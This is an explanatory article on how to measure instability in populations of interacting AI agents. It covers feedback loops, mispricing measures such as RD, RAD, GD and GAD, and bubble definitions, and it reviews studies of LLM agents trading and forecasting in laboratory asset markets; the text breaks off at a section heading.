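# Quantitative measures of instability in populations of interacting AI agents

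## What counts as instability in a population of AI agents?

Measures of instability in populations of interacting AI agents quantify how much, how fast and how unpredictably the agents' joint behaviour changes. Most come from finance, where economists have spent decades measuring bubbles and crashes among human traders, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and actions, often to reach a specified goal. In an LLM agent, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) makes the decisions. An agent population is many agents acting in a shared environment, where the actions of some become inputs to others. The environment may be a stock market, an electricity grid whose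 controllers all monitor the same tariff, or a forum where agents read each other's posts before they vote.

Instability is the movement that agents add by reacting to an initial change and to each other, so a large movement alone doesn't show it. If a mine floods and the mining company's shares lose a fifth of their price within a minute, the market may be working well, since the company is now worth less.

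### Shocks from outside and amplification from within

Feedback occurs when a system's output returns to it as input. Positive feedback reinforces the original change, and negative feedback counteracts it. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, use this distinction to separate shocks that come from outside a system (exogenous) from shocks that the system generates or amplifies itself (endogenous).

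Danielsson and Shin use the example of the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway violently within moments of opening on 10 June 2000 and then stayed shut for more than 18 months. Each walker exerts a small sideways force of about 25 newtons, and these forces should mostly cancel out when people step independently. But when the deck moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which pushed the deck further and made people adjust again. In the engineers' later tests, the sway grew only slightly as the crowd increased to 156 people, and then sharply with ten more. Danielsson and Shin draw two conditions from the case, that individuals react to their environment and that their actions change it, and a population of AI agents can meet both.

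Suppose a share trades at 100, and a group of agents sells when the price falls, selling more the further it falls. For every 1 the price drops, their sales push it down by another 0.6. If bad news takes 5 off the price, the agents' sales take off 3 more, their reaction to that takes off 1.8, then 1.08, and so on. The total fall is 5 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5, of which the news accounts for 5 and the agents for 7.5.

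The figure 0.6 is the loop gain, which is how much further change each unit of change causes in the next round of reactions. If the loop gain is 1 or more, the sum of the changes has no limit, and the fall continues until something outside the rule stops it, such as a new buyer or a trading halt. This is the clearest case of runaway dynamics, in which agents' reactions to a change push it further.

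| Loop gain | Price after the news | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 95 | 92 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| 1.2 | 95 | 89 | 81.8 | 73.2 | 62.8 | no level |
| −0.6 | 95 | 98 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 |

The agents in the middle row can be identical to those in the top row. If there are twice as many of them but no more buyers, the gain doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, and the market collapses after bad news that it would previously have absorbed. The agents in the bottom row buy after a fall and sell after a rise, so the feedback is negative and the price recovers part of the loss. Negative feedback can also be too strong. At a gain of −1.2, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

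Real trading rules resemble the example. *Bubbles and Market Crashes* lists stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price has dropped far enough, and forced sales when a lender demands more collateral. Danielsson and Shin report estimates that, before the crash of October 1987, funds worth around $100 billion followed formal "portfolio insurance" programmes, which sold shares as prices fell. That was only about 3 per cent of the market's value, though other traders followed similar rules informally. The market lost about 10 per cent between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. Under their formulas, the funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares over those days, but they sold only about $4 billion. They still had the rest to sell when trading opened on Monday the 19th, the day of the crash.

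The same algebra applies to agents that do not trade. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, model a fleet of agents whose activity depends on what the others do. In their model, harm scales with a multiplier of 1 / (1 − λ), which grows as agents defer more to their peers. They use illustrative parameter values and leave open how to estimate them from real deployments.

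### Prices, order books and value

In a market, the loop gain depends partly on the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Say the book holds offers to buy 10 shares at 99, 10 at 98 and 10 at 94. An agent that sells 5 shares gets 99 for each. An agent that sells 25 uses up the first two offers and part of the third, and the last publicly recorded price is 94. With fewer offers in the book, the same sale moves the price further. Other agents can see both the price and the book, which creates further feedback loops, according to *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021). The paper attributes most large price jumps to cascades that start from small fluctuations inside the market, though it notes that many economists remain very sceptical of this.

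Analysts compare price moves across assets using the return, which is the change in price divided by the earlier price, (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) / pₜ₋₁, where pₜ is the price in period t. A fall from 100 to 95 is a return of −5 per cent. Many papers instead use the logarithm of the price ratio, here −5.1 per cent, because logarithmic returns over successive periods can be added to get the logarithmic return over the whole span.

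A return measures how much an asset's price moved, but not whether the move was justified. Judging that requires the asset's fundamental value, which is what it is worth given its future payments. An asset that pays 3 a year forever is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60 at an interest rate of 5 per cent, and 75 at 4 per cent. An analyst who sees a price of 70 may therefore call the asset 17 per cent overpriced or 7 per cent underpriced, depending on which rate she thinks is right. With a real company, she has to guess the payments too. Arguments about whether a real market was in a bubble often go unresolved because people disagree about the right rate and the future payments.

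### The laboratory asset market

Experimenters get around the problem by inventing the asset. Porter and Smith describe the classic design in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*. Each participant starts with some cash and some shares and can trade over 15 periods in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices. A share pays a random dividend each period, $0.24 on average, and nothing else. Its fundamental value is therefore $0.24 times the number of dividends left, which falls from $3.60 before the first period to $0.24 before the last. The experimenter announces this value to everyone before each period and pays out the final balances in real money.

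If shares trade at $2.88 in period 8, they are 50 per cent overpriced. Mispricing, the gap between market price and fundamental value, is measurable here because hopes for the company's future cannot explain it. *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Williams, Suchanek and Smith, 1988) reports that 14 of 22 markets with human traders produced a bubble and then a crash, even though everyone had been told the fundamental value. Experience with the market made bubbles rarer but did not eliminate them.

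A second design dispenses with trading. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, took over an experiment that economists had first run with human forecasters and gave the seats to LLM agents. Six agents forecast the next price in each of 50 periods, and earn more the closer they come. A formula turns their forecasts into the current price:

pₜ = (average forecast for period t + 1, plus 3) / 1.05

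The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent, so the fundamental value is 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If all six forecast 120, the price is 117.1. Forecasts are therefore nearly self-fulfilling, with only a weak pull back towards 60.

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, compared a market of this kind with one in which the feedback is negative. There the price is 20/21 × (123 − average forecast), plus a little noise, so that an average forecast of 70 produces a price of about 50.5. Farming works somewhat like this: growers who expect high prices plant more, and the larger harvest brings the price down. With negative feedback, agents running on GPT-4 settled near 60 in 10 to 15 rounds, provided they could see their reasoning from at least three earlier rounds. When they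 could see only one, they did not settle at all.

In the positive-feedback market, GPT-4 agents with the longer memory quickly settled at a stable but wrong price, slightly above 60. This error would show up in a measure of mispricing but not in a measure of turbulence, which is a reason to keep the two measures separate. Both models are from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction does not depend on the model. It matters for what Reid and colleagues call validity, which includes whether an assessment measures what it claims to.

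### Why tests of single agents miss the problem

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the broadest survey of these risks. It lists "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that can make groups of agents fail. The report treats the population as a dynamical system, meaning a system whose state changes over time according to a set of rules. The state consists of the agents' actions and their environment, and also includes their strategies if the agents learn.

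Such systems can enter feedback loops, as trading algorithms did in the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. They can also cycle without settling, or become chaotic, so that tiny initial differences grow until the system's behaviour can't be predicted. They can also go through a phase transition, an abrupt change in overall behaviour after a small adjustment, as when the loop gain in the example above rises from 0.9 to 1.1. In early 2025, most of Hammond and colleagues' evidence came from small abstract games with simple learning programs, and they knew of no case of chaos among frontier AI systems.

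They also complained that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. A typical test gives an agent fixed inputs and grades its response. The agent that sells when the price falls would pass, because cutting losses is sensible and its sale doesn't move the price in the test. As Reid and colleagues write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, go further and define emergent behaviour as behaviour that cannot be deduced from that of the single components. That seems stronger than the argument needs. Anyone who knows the selling rule, the number of agents and the state of the order book can calculate the collapse in the example, but the single-agent test supplies only the rule.

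Even the rule an LLM agent follows may change depending on the other agents in the market. Saxena and colleagues found that some frontier models keep to the fundamental value when all six agents run on the same model, but begin to follow trends when they share a market with trend-followers. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents ran on models that produce bubbles in single-model markets, so profiling each model separately would have predicted those mixed markets poorly.

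### What a measure can read

One of several places to look for instability in a population is the record of what each agent does inside it, such as its forecasts, trades or votes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used such records to estimate how strongly each forecaster extends the latest price change into the future. For people, the average was 0.67 in markets with positive feedback and zero in markets with negative feedback, and the LLM agents showed the same contrast. An agent's written reasons are a less reliable record. At the top of one bubble, a GPT-3.5 agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further but cut its forecast by 2.5 in the same round, which was enough to halt the climb.

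The aggregate state is a single number for the whole population, such as a price, the load on a grid or the share of votes for an option. It is often all that outsiders can see, but very different sets of individual states can produce the same number. In the forecasting market, the price is 60 whether all six agents forecast 60 or three forecast 20 and three forecast 100.

Instability can also mean that outcomes vary across runs, where a run is one complete repetition of an experiment or simulation. Suppose a hundred agents vote between two options, and the experimenter repeats the vote ten times. In five runs all of them choose A, and in the other five all of them choose B. The average vote for A is 50 per cent, the same as in a population that splits evenly every time, and only the spread distinguishes the two cases. Saxena and colleagues saw something similar when they mixed models, with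 identical set-ups producing anything from a steady price at the fundamental value to repeated bubbles.

An average over runs can hide how unstable the individual runs were. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports a laboratory market of LLM agents with a fundamental value of 14. The mean price over all models and simulations rises above 14 and falls back within 20 rounds. A smooth rise and fall in the mean could come from a mild bubble in every run or from severe bubbles in a few. Comparing the individual runs would show which, but real markets don't allow this because there is only one run to observe.

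### Describing, detecting, forecasting

A statistic that describes a finished run well can work badly as a live alarm. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. This rule is clear and easy to apply to a finished run, but it cannot detect a bubble in a live run until the third period above that threshold. They also date a bubble's peak by a local maximum in the price, which an observer can identify only after the price has fallen.

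The tolerable delay in detecting instability depends on how fast the agents act. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) considers it plausible that AI assistants will negotiate with each other at increasingly high frequency, much as programs already trade shares, and faster than people can react. A detector for such a population would have to use the data available at the time and trigger an automatic response.

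Forecasting also requires a statistic that changes before the price does and rarely gives false alarms. Laboratory markets with human traders offer a modest precedent. Porter and Smith report that the number of bids minus the number of offers in one period helps to predict the change in the average price in the next, and that it often predicts turning points, which the traders' own forecasts missed. Their equation accounted for between 4 and 63 per cent of the variation in price changes, depending on the experiment.

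## How far has the price moved from what the asset is worth?

A laboratory market produces one gap between price and fundamental value per period, so experimenters need to turn the series into a single number before they can compare markets. They used to do this in many different ways. *Bubble measures in experimental asset markets* (Stöckl, Huber and Kirchler, 2010) reviewed the common measures and set out criteria for a good one. It should relate the price to the fundamental value, rise as the gap between them widens, and be independent of both the number of periods and the absolute level of the fundamental value. None of the measures then in use met all the criteria.

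Some measures of mispricing have obvious flaws. The number of shares traded contains no information about what a share is worth. Subtracting the smallest gap between price and fundamental value from the largest gives zero if every price is exactly 50 per cent too high. Total dispersion, which adds up the absolute gap between the median price and the fundamental value in each period, looks more sensible. But *Bubble or no Bubble* (Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl, 2009) points out that the total depends on how long the market runs and how expensive the asset is. In all three markets below, the price is always 10 per cent too high.

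| Market | Total dispersion | Average gap | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods, value 100, price 110 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 20 periods, value 100, price 110 | 200 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 periods, value 1,000, price 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

Averaging the gaps instead of adding them removes the effect of the market's length but not that of the price level. The last column shows relative absolute deviation (RAD), one of the two measures that Stöckl and colleagues proposed. The other is relative deviation (RD), which keeps the sign of each gap:

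RD = [(1/T) × Σ (pₜ − vₜ)] / v̄

RAD = [(1/T) × Σ |pₜ − vₜ|] / v̄

Here T is the number of periods, Σ sums over them, vₜ is the fundamental value in period t, and v̄ is the average fundamental value over the whole market. The price pₜ is the mean price in period t, weighted by trade size.

Dividing the gap between price and value by the average value, instead of by each period's own value, matters when the value changes. In the classic laboratory design, the share is worth only $0.24 before the last dividend. If it trades at $0.72, the gap of $0.48 is 200 per cent of that period's value but 25 per cent of the average value, $1.92. Dividing by each period's own value would make the last few periods dominate the result. Saxena and colleagues do divide period by period, but the fundamental value in their market is always 60, so both methods give the same result.

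Kirchler and colleagues had each group of ten students trade in two markets. In one, the fundamental value started at 50 and fell by 5 each period. In the other, it moved at random, and the traders received fairly precise signals about it. RAD averaged about 0.72 in the first market and 0.13 in the second, and RD averaged about 0.51 and 0.05. The same people traded in both, so the design of the asset must account for much of the difference. A RAD from LLM agents in one design therefore can't be compared with a RAD from humans in another.

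### The unit of account

Shares trade for money, so one can quote the price of a share in money or the price of money in shares. Powell (2014) objects in *Measuring mispricing in experimental markets* that RD and RAD depend on this choice, which he considers arbitrary.

Suppose a share worth 100 trades at 50 in one period and at 200 in the next. The gaps are −50 and +100, which average +25, so RD is +0.25. If we price money in shares instead, one unit of money is worth 0.01 shares and trades at 0.02 and then 0.005. The average price is 0.0125, so RD is again +0.25. By this measure, shares and money are each overpriced relative to the other, which can't be true. If shares were 25 per cent overpriced, money would have to be 20 per cent underpriced, because 1 / 1.25 = 0.80.

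The trouble comes from the arithmetic average. Halving a price takes off 50 per cent and doubling it adds 100 per cent, although the two moves cancel out when they follow each other. Powell averages the ratios of price to value geometrically instead, which leads to geometric deviation (GD) and geometric absolute deviation (GAD):

GD = (p₁/v₁ × p₂/v₂ × … × p_T/v_T)^(1/T) − 1

GAD = exp[(1/T) × Σ |ln(pₜ/vₜ)|] − 1

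For prices of 50 and 200, GD is (0.5 × 2)^(1/2) − 1 = 0 in any unit. GAD is 1, because the price is off by a factor of two in both periods. The 2014 paper used the abbreviation GAD for the signed measure, so its meaning depends on the paper. Powell (2016), in *Numeraire independence and the measurement of mispricing in experimental asset markets*, adopted the current names and showed that, under some additional assumptions, only the geometric mean is independent of the unit.

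In one human market that Powell reanalysed, the shares were overpriced by 16.7 per cent according to RD with money as the unit, but underpriced by 13.7 per cent with shares as the unit. According to GD, they were overpriced by 2.9 per cent. The price was too high in the middle of the market and too low towards the end, and the choice of unit determined which phase counted more in RD.

The way mispricing is calculated can change an experiment's conclusion. Powell and Shestakova (2017), in *The robustness of mispricing results in experimental asset markets*, recalculated 144 published comparisons between experimental conditions, using geometric averages, shorter time intervals and adjustments for differences between markets. In 41 of them (28.5 per cent), the result gained or lost statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. Changing only the type of average had this effect in about 15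 per cent of comparisons. These shares are large enough that a study should report both kinds of average.

Interval length changed the significance of only about 2 per cent of comparisons, but it can greatly change GD itself. In one set of markets, average GD fell from 35.8 to 2.6 per cent when Powell cut the intervals from 150 seconds to one second. Two studies' GD figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same interval length.

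The geometric measures also have weaknesses. They use each period's own ratio of price to value, so if an asset's value falls over time, the last periods have more influence than they do in RD and RAD. They are also very sensitive to prices near zero. For a share worth 100, a price of 1 adds as much to GAD as a price of 10,000. And the unit isn't always arbitrary, since cash is a fairly natural choice if an experiment pays its participants in cash. The objection that the unit is arbitrary seems stronger for agents that barter without money, trading computing time for data, for example.

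### A ten-period example

Take a share with a constant fundamental value of 100 that booms, crashes below its value and recovers.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 110 | 130 | 160 | 190 | 150 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Gap / value | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0 |
| ln(price / value) | 0 | 0.095 | 0.262 | 0.470 | 0.642 | 0.405 | −0.105 | −0.223 | −0.051 | 0 |

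The gaps in the second row add up to 2.05, so RD is 0.205. Their absolute values add up to 2.75, so RAD is 0.275. The logarithms in the third row average 0.150, so GD is about 0.16. Their absolute values average 0.225, so GAD is about 0.25.

RD doesn't show the crash, because the three underpriced periods offset part of the boom. RAD includes the crash but doesn't show its direction, since the same prices mirrored around 100 would produce the same RAD. Half the sum of RAD and RD, 0.24, is the contribution of the overpriced periods, and half their difference, 0.035, is that of the underpriced ones.

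GD and GAD understate the height of the boom in money terms. A price of 190 is 90 per cent above a value of 100, but the logarithm of the ratio is only 0.642. However, GD and GAD don't depend on whether money or shares are the unit of measurement. If shares were the unit, RD would imply that the shares were 12 per cent overpriced instead of 20.5 per cent, and RAD would fall from 0.275 to 0.19.

None of the four measures depends on the order of the prices, so shuffling the ten prices to put 190 directly before 80 would leave them all unchanged. They also don't show the peak, since a price stuck at 120.5 for all ten periods has the same RD of 0.205. Peaks, durations and sudden drops require separate measures.

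### LLM agents that mostly stay close to the value

Saxena and colleagues report RD, RAD, GD and GAD for their forecasting markets. Two other studies put LLM agents into a trading market and measured mispricing by the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between price and fundamental value. In the ten-period example it is 1,572.5. If the share were worth 10 instead of 100 and everything else shrank in proportion, it would be 15.7, so the measure fails the criterion about the level of the fundamental value. Both studies used an asset worth 14, so their figures are at least comparable with each other. The square root of the error, divided by the fundamental value, is easier to interpret because it gives a typical gap as a fraction of that value. It is 0.40 in the example, and it is never smaller than RAD because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

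The earlier of the two studies is *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*. Each agent starts with 4 shares and 100 units of cash and can trade over 30 periods. Each period, cash earns 5 per cent interest and a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. The experimenters buy each share back for 14 at the end. A share held through the last period therefore brings in 14.7 on average, which is what 14 in cash would grow to. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the fundamental value stays at 14 throughout.

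In each period the agents submit orders and forecasts, and a call auction sets the single price at which the most shares trade. The agents also write notes to themselves that they can read in later rounds. Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market, and 19 markets with human traders for comparison. They also calculated the correlation between each model's price path and the average human price path.

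| Traders | Mean squared error | Typical gap, % of value | Correlation with human prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 5 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 6 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 13 | −0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 17 | −0.11 |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 30 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 37 | 0.49 |
| Humans (average price) | 429.80 | 148 | – |

Every model's prices stayed much closer to the fundamental value than the humans' prices, which averaged 31.31, more than twice what the share was worth. Henning and colleagues conclude that LLM agents are "textbook-rational" on the whole and shouldn't replace people in such experiments.

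The squared error does not show whether prices were too high or too low. Gemini 1.5 Pro's agents sold the share well below 14 and later bid it back up, a kind of reverse bubble, and their mean price of 13.43 corresponds to an RD of −0.04. The correlation compares the shapes of price movements and ignores their size, so a rise from 14 to 16 and back could match a human bubble perfectly. It can also be similar for different failures. Grok-2's markets boomed and crashed, while GPT-3.5's prices climbed steadily and never came back, but both correlations are around 0.5.

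The size of GPT-3.5's bubble is uncertain. In the early version of the paper, its mean price is 16.48 with a standard deviation of 0.92, which implies a squared error of about 7, not 26. GPT-3.5 is one of the two worst models on either figure.

Henning and colleagues then mixed four agents from each of the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the three runs. In the other, a bubble formed that was lower than the average human one, and trading picked up towards its end.

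### The same asset, with bubbles

*Dissecting AI Trading* uses the same asset, the same kind of auction and the same notes from one round to the next, but with 20 trading periods and 14 models. In its single-model markets, again with 20 agents each, pricing errors varied widely between models, so the hump in the overall mean price does not reflect a mild bubble in every market. Six models had squared errors below 0.4, or a typical gap of less than 5 per cent. Six others had errors above 18, or a typical gap of at least 30 per cent, and two fell in between. Prices in the DeepSeek V3 market were almost exact, with an error of 0.001. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest error, 113.8, or a typical gap of 76 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model of the same size from the same developer, had an error of 0.05.

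The agents that overpaid can't have been ignorant of the value, because the prompt stated that it was 14 at all times. Their forecasts followed recent prices anyway. A rise of 10 per cent in the latest period raised the return they expected over the next ten periods by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. They then traded on these forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. When the price was above 14, their notes also referred more often to selling the share on to someone else at a higher price. (A separate language model scored the notes, so this part of the evidence depends on its judgement.)

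The study also tested whether instructions could change the mispricing. Its benchmark of 16.96 appears to be the mean price without any extra instructions, which would correspond to an RD of 0.21. A prompt that encouraged agents to buy overvalued shares for resale raised the price to 22.02, an RD of 0.57. A prompt that discouraged this lowered it to 15.44, an RD of 0.10. Switching from one paragraph of instructions to the other therefore changed the average price by almost half the asset's fundamental value.

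Its mixed markets contained 12 agents from each of two models. In several pairings, the error fell between those the two models produced on their own. For example, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini together produced far less mispricing than GPT-4o Mini alone. But some pairings were about as bad as the worse of the two models. The detailed results give only one mixed-market figure for each model and don't identify its partners. Llama 3.3's error rises from 0.05 to 8.3 in mixed markets and GPT-4o Mini's falls from 106 to 53, but we can't tell how much these changes depend on which models they traded with.

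### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Henning and colleagues compare their agents with human traders, who greatly overpriced this asset, while *Dissecting AI Trading* compares its agents mainly with the fundamental value. Even Llama 3.1's typical gap of 76 per cent is about half the human average, so LLM agents can misprice an asset less than people do and still produce bubbles.

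The choice of models also matters, since only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear in both studies. But even these two models have errors about 35 times larger in the second study than in the first. GPT-4o's error is 0.79 in the first and 27.6 in the second, and Claude's is 0.54 and 18.5.

Some of this difference may come from how the error was calculated. Claude's mean price in the first study was 14.65 with a standard deviation of 1.00, which implies an error of about 1.4 across individual prices, not 0.54. The lower figure would make sense if Henning and colleagues averaged the three price paths before calculating the error, because ups and downs in different runs would then cancel out. But that would explain only a factor of two or three, and most of the difference would remain unexplained.

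The shorter market is not a convincing explanation either, since it should, if anything, have had smaller bubbles. Kirchler and colleagues note that earlier experiments linked excess cash to bubbles. Here, cash builds up through interest and dividends, so an agent that never trades ends up with about 620 units after 30 periods but only about 360 after 20.

A difference in the trading rules seems a more plausible explanation. Henning and colleagues kept order prices near the last market price (within 20 per cent, on the human traders' screens), whereas *Dissecting AI Trading* only instructed agents to give a positive whole number. A limit like this slows a bubble but can't prevent one, since prices in the human markets reached 102. The agents in the later study also saw prices for only the last three periods, which may have encouraged them to follow trends. Nobody has varied these details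 one at a time, so the cause is unknown. For now, a mispricing figure describes a model in a particular market with a particular prompt, not the model alone.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tests three models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a market with a different design. LLM agents trade alongside a market maker and "noise traders", which buy and sell random amounts. With all three models, the price tracked the fundamental value more closely as LLM agents replaced noise traders. However, improving on random trading is easy. The agents also had accurate information about the value, so the result can't be used to predict prices in a market where they all share the same wrong estimate.

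## How large, how long and how sudden are the booms and crashes?

Most measures of a boom's shape use the gap between price and fundamental value as a share of that value, (pₜ − vₜ) / vₜ. In the ten-period example, the gap grows from 0 to 0.90 in period 5, falls to −0.20 in period 8 and then closes.

| Measure | Definition | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum relative deviation (RDMAX) | largest gap | (190 − 100) / 100 | 0.90 |
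| Amplitude | largest gap minus the smallest gap before the peak | 0.90 − 0 | 0.90 |
| Crash size | smallest gap after the peak minus the largest gap | −0.20 − 0.90 | −1.10 |
| Duration | consecutive periods in which the price moves further above the value | periods 2 to 5 | 4 |
| Time to form | periods from the start of the bubble to its peak | from period 2 to period 5 | 3 |
| Half-life | periods from the peak until the price is below half its peak | below 95 in period 7 | 2 |

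*Bubbles and Financial Professionals* (Weitzel, Huber and colleagues, 2020) uses the first three definitions. The last two come from Saxena and colleagues, who date a bubble's start to the earliest period from which the price stays above the fundamental value until the peak. A small dip in price on the way up interrupts the duration but not the time to form.

A second definition of amplitude is the largest gap minus the smallest gap over the whole market. In the example, that is 0.90 − (−0.20) = 1.10. The smallest gap here came after the peak, so this version measures the crash rather than the boom. Amplitudes from two studies are comparable only if both studies choose the trough in the same way.

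RDMAX and amplitude also differ if an asset is overpriced from the start. Huber, Bindra and Kleinlercher's *Appendix to ‘Design-features of bubble-prone experimental asset markets with a constant FV’* lists one human market that was overpriced but had no boom. Its RDMAX was 35 per cent and its amplitude was zero, presumably because its highest price came in the first period.

RDMAX depends on a single price, so it is sensitive to how a study records prices. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, when the highest bid is below the lowest offer, the market program reports the midpoint between the two as the price, so the peak can be a price at which nobody traded. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018), in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, leave periods without trades out of their analysis.

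Half-life has a different problem because it measures when the price halves, not when its gap above fundamental value halves. In the example, half of the peak is 95, which is below the fundamental value of 100. If the price had returned to 100 and stayed there, it would never have fallen to half its peak, and the half-life would have been undefined. Saxena and colleagues avoid this by calculating half-life only for peaks above five times the fundamental value.

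### When does a boom count as a bubble?

Many papers report how often a bubble formed, which requires a yes-or-no rule. Economists have not agreed on one. The ten-period example nearly doubles in price and then loses more than half of its peak, yet it fails three of the rules in use:

- An older rule that Weitzel and colleagues cite requires, among other things, a price at least 13.9 per cent above the fundamental value for five consecutive periods. The example manages four.
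- Kopányi-Peuker and Weber require the mean price to be at least twice the fundamental value. In the example it is 1.2 times the value.
- Saxena and colleagues' threshold is five times the fundamental value. The example peaks at 1.9 times.

Weitzel and colleagues instead take their thresholds from data. Their benchmark is a set of 21 markets in which traders have little cash. They count a bubble only if RDMAX, amplitude and crash size are all more than about 1.7 standard deviations from their benchmark means. This adapts the rule to the market, but the result depends on the choice of benchmark.

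The rules also differ on which price patterns count as bubbles. Weitzel and colleagues' rule requires a crash, so it excludes a market that stays overpriced until the end. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber's rule would include that market if the price was high enough, but they note that it can miss a sharp bubble that bursts early, because the many accurate prices afterwards pull down the mean.

Saxena and colleagues checked whether the choice of rule affected their results. They classified 188 runs in 19 ways, using 15 versions of their rule and four of the mean-price rule. They compared the classifications using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two rules always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Every pair scored above 0.85. Agreement was probably this high because the price in most of their markets either stayed fairly close to 60 or rose into the hundreds, and almost any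 threshold separates those two groups. With more runs like the ten-period example, agreement would be lower.

### Fifteen models in the same market

The runs come from the forecasting market described earlier, with six agents, 50 periods and a fundamental value of 60. The agents know the average dividend and the interest rate, so they can calculate the fundamental value, but they don't know the price formula or each other's forecasts. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and one that misses by 7 or more earns nothing. Forecasts can't exceed 1,000, but agents learn this only if they try to go higher. Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, using six copies of one model in each market, and compared them with six groups of people from the original experiment.

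| Forecasters | Runs | RD | RDMAX | Runs with a bubble | Time to form | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 6.17 | 14.21 | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 6.08 | 14.90 | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 3.25 | 14.32 | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Humans | 6 | 2.40 | 12.16 | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 2.12 | 6.13 | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 | 1.42 | 12.50 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
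| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | – | – |

Four models formed a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in six of 15 runs. The other ten never did. Three of them (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash) kept the price at or very near 60, while the other seven made moderate errors. GPT-4o Mini's errors were the largest, with an average price 26 per cent too high.

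The cap on forecasts limits RDMAX. If all six agents forecast the maximum of 1,000, the price is 1,003 / 1.05 = 955, which gives an RDMAX of 14.9. OLMO-Think's average is 14.90, so it reached this limit in practically every run, and o3-mini and Qwen3-14B came close. RDMAX therefore can't show which of the three would have produced the largest bubble without a cap. RD still distinguishes Qwen3-14B from the other two, whose prices stayed high for much longer.

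The choice of measure can change which model looks less stable. o3 had a lower average RD than Qwen3-32B (1.42 against 2.12) but about twice the average RDMAX (12.50 against 6.13). Qwen3-32B's averages combine nine runs without a bubble and six with one. If the nine peaked below twice the fundamental value, the six must have had an average RDMAX of at least 13.8, higher than o3's. The difference is then that o3 formed a bubble in every run but it burst quickly, whereas Qwen3-32B formed bubbles less often but they lasted. An operator who wants to avoid any spike would therefore prefer Qwen3-32B, but o3 would be better for one more concerned about long periods of wrong prices.

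The choice of bubble rule also matters most for o3. Its RD corresponds to a mean price of about 145, which is below the 180 threshold in the strictest version of the mean-price rule. Under that version, at least one of o3's six runs, and probably most of them, would no longer count as a bubble. Six runs out of 188 hardly affect kappa, so overall agreement can be high even if the rules classify o3's runs differently.

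Saxena and colleagues link bubbles to a model's score on three reasoning and science benchmarks and to how strongly it extrapolates from past prices. They tested extrapolation by showing every model the same gently accelerating price history. Bubbles came from models that had middling scores and extrapolated strongly. The models with the highest scores generally worked out the asset's value and stuck to it.

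Reasoning also directly affected whether bubbles formed. Qwen3-14B formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning switched on and in none of 40 with it off. Adding an instruction to the non-reasoning version's prompt to look for curved trends in the price brought bubbles back in 52 per cent of runs. A bubble rate, like a mispricing figure, therefore applies to a model with particular settings.

### How the shapes compare with human bubbles

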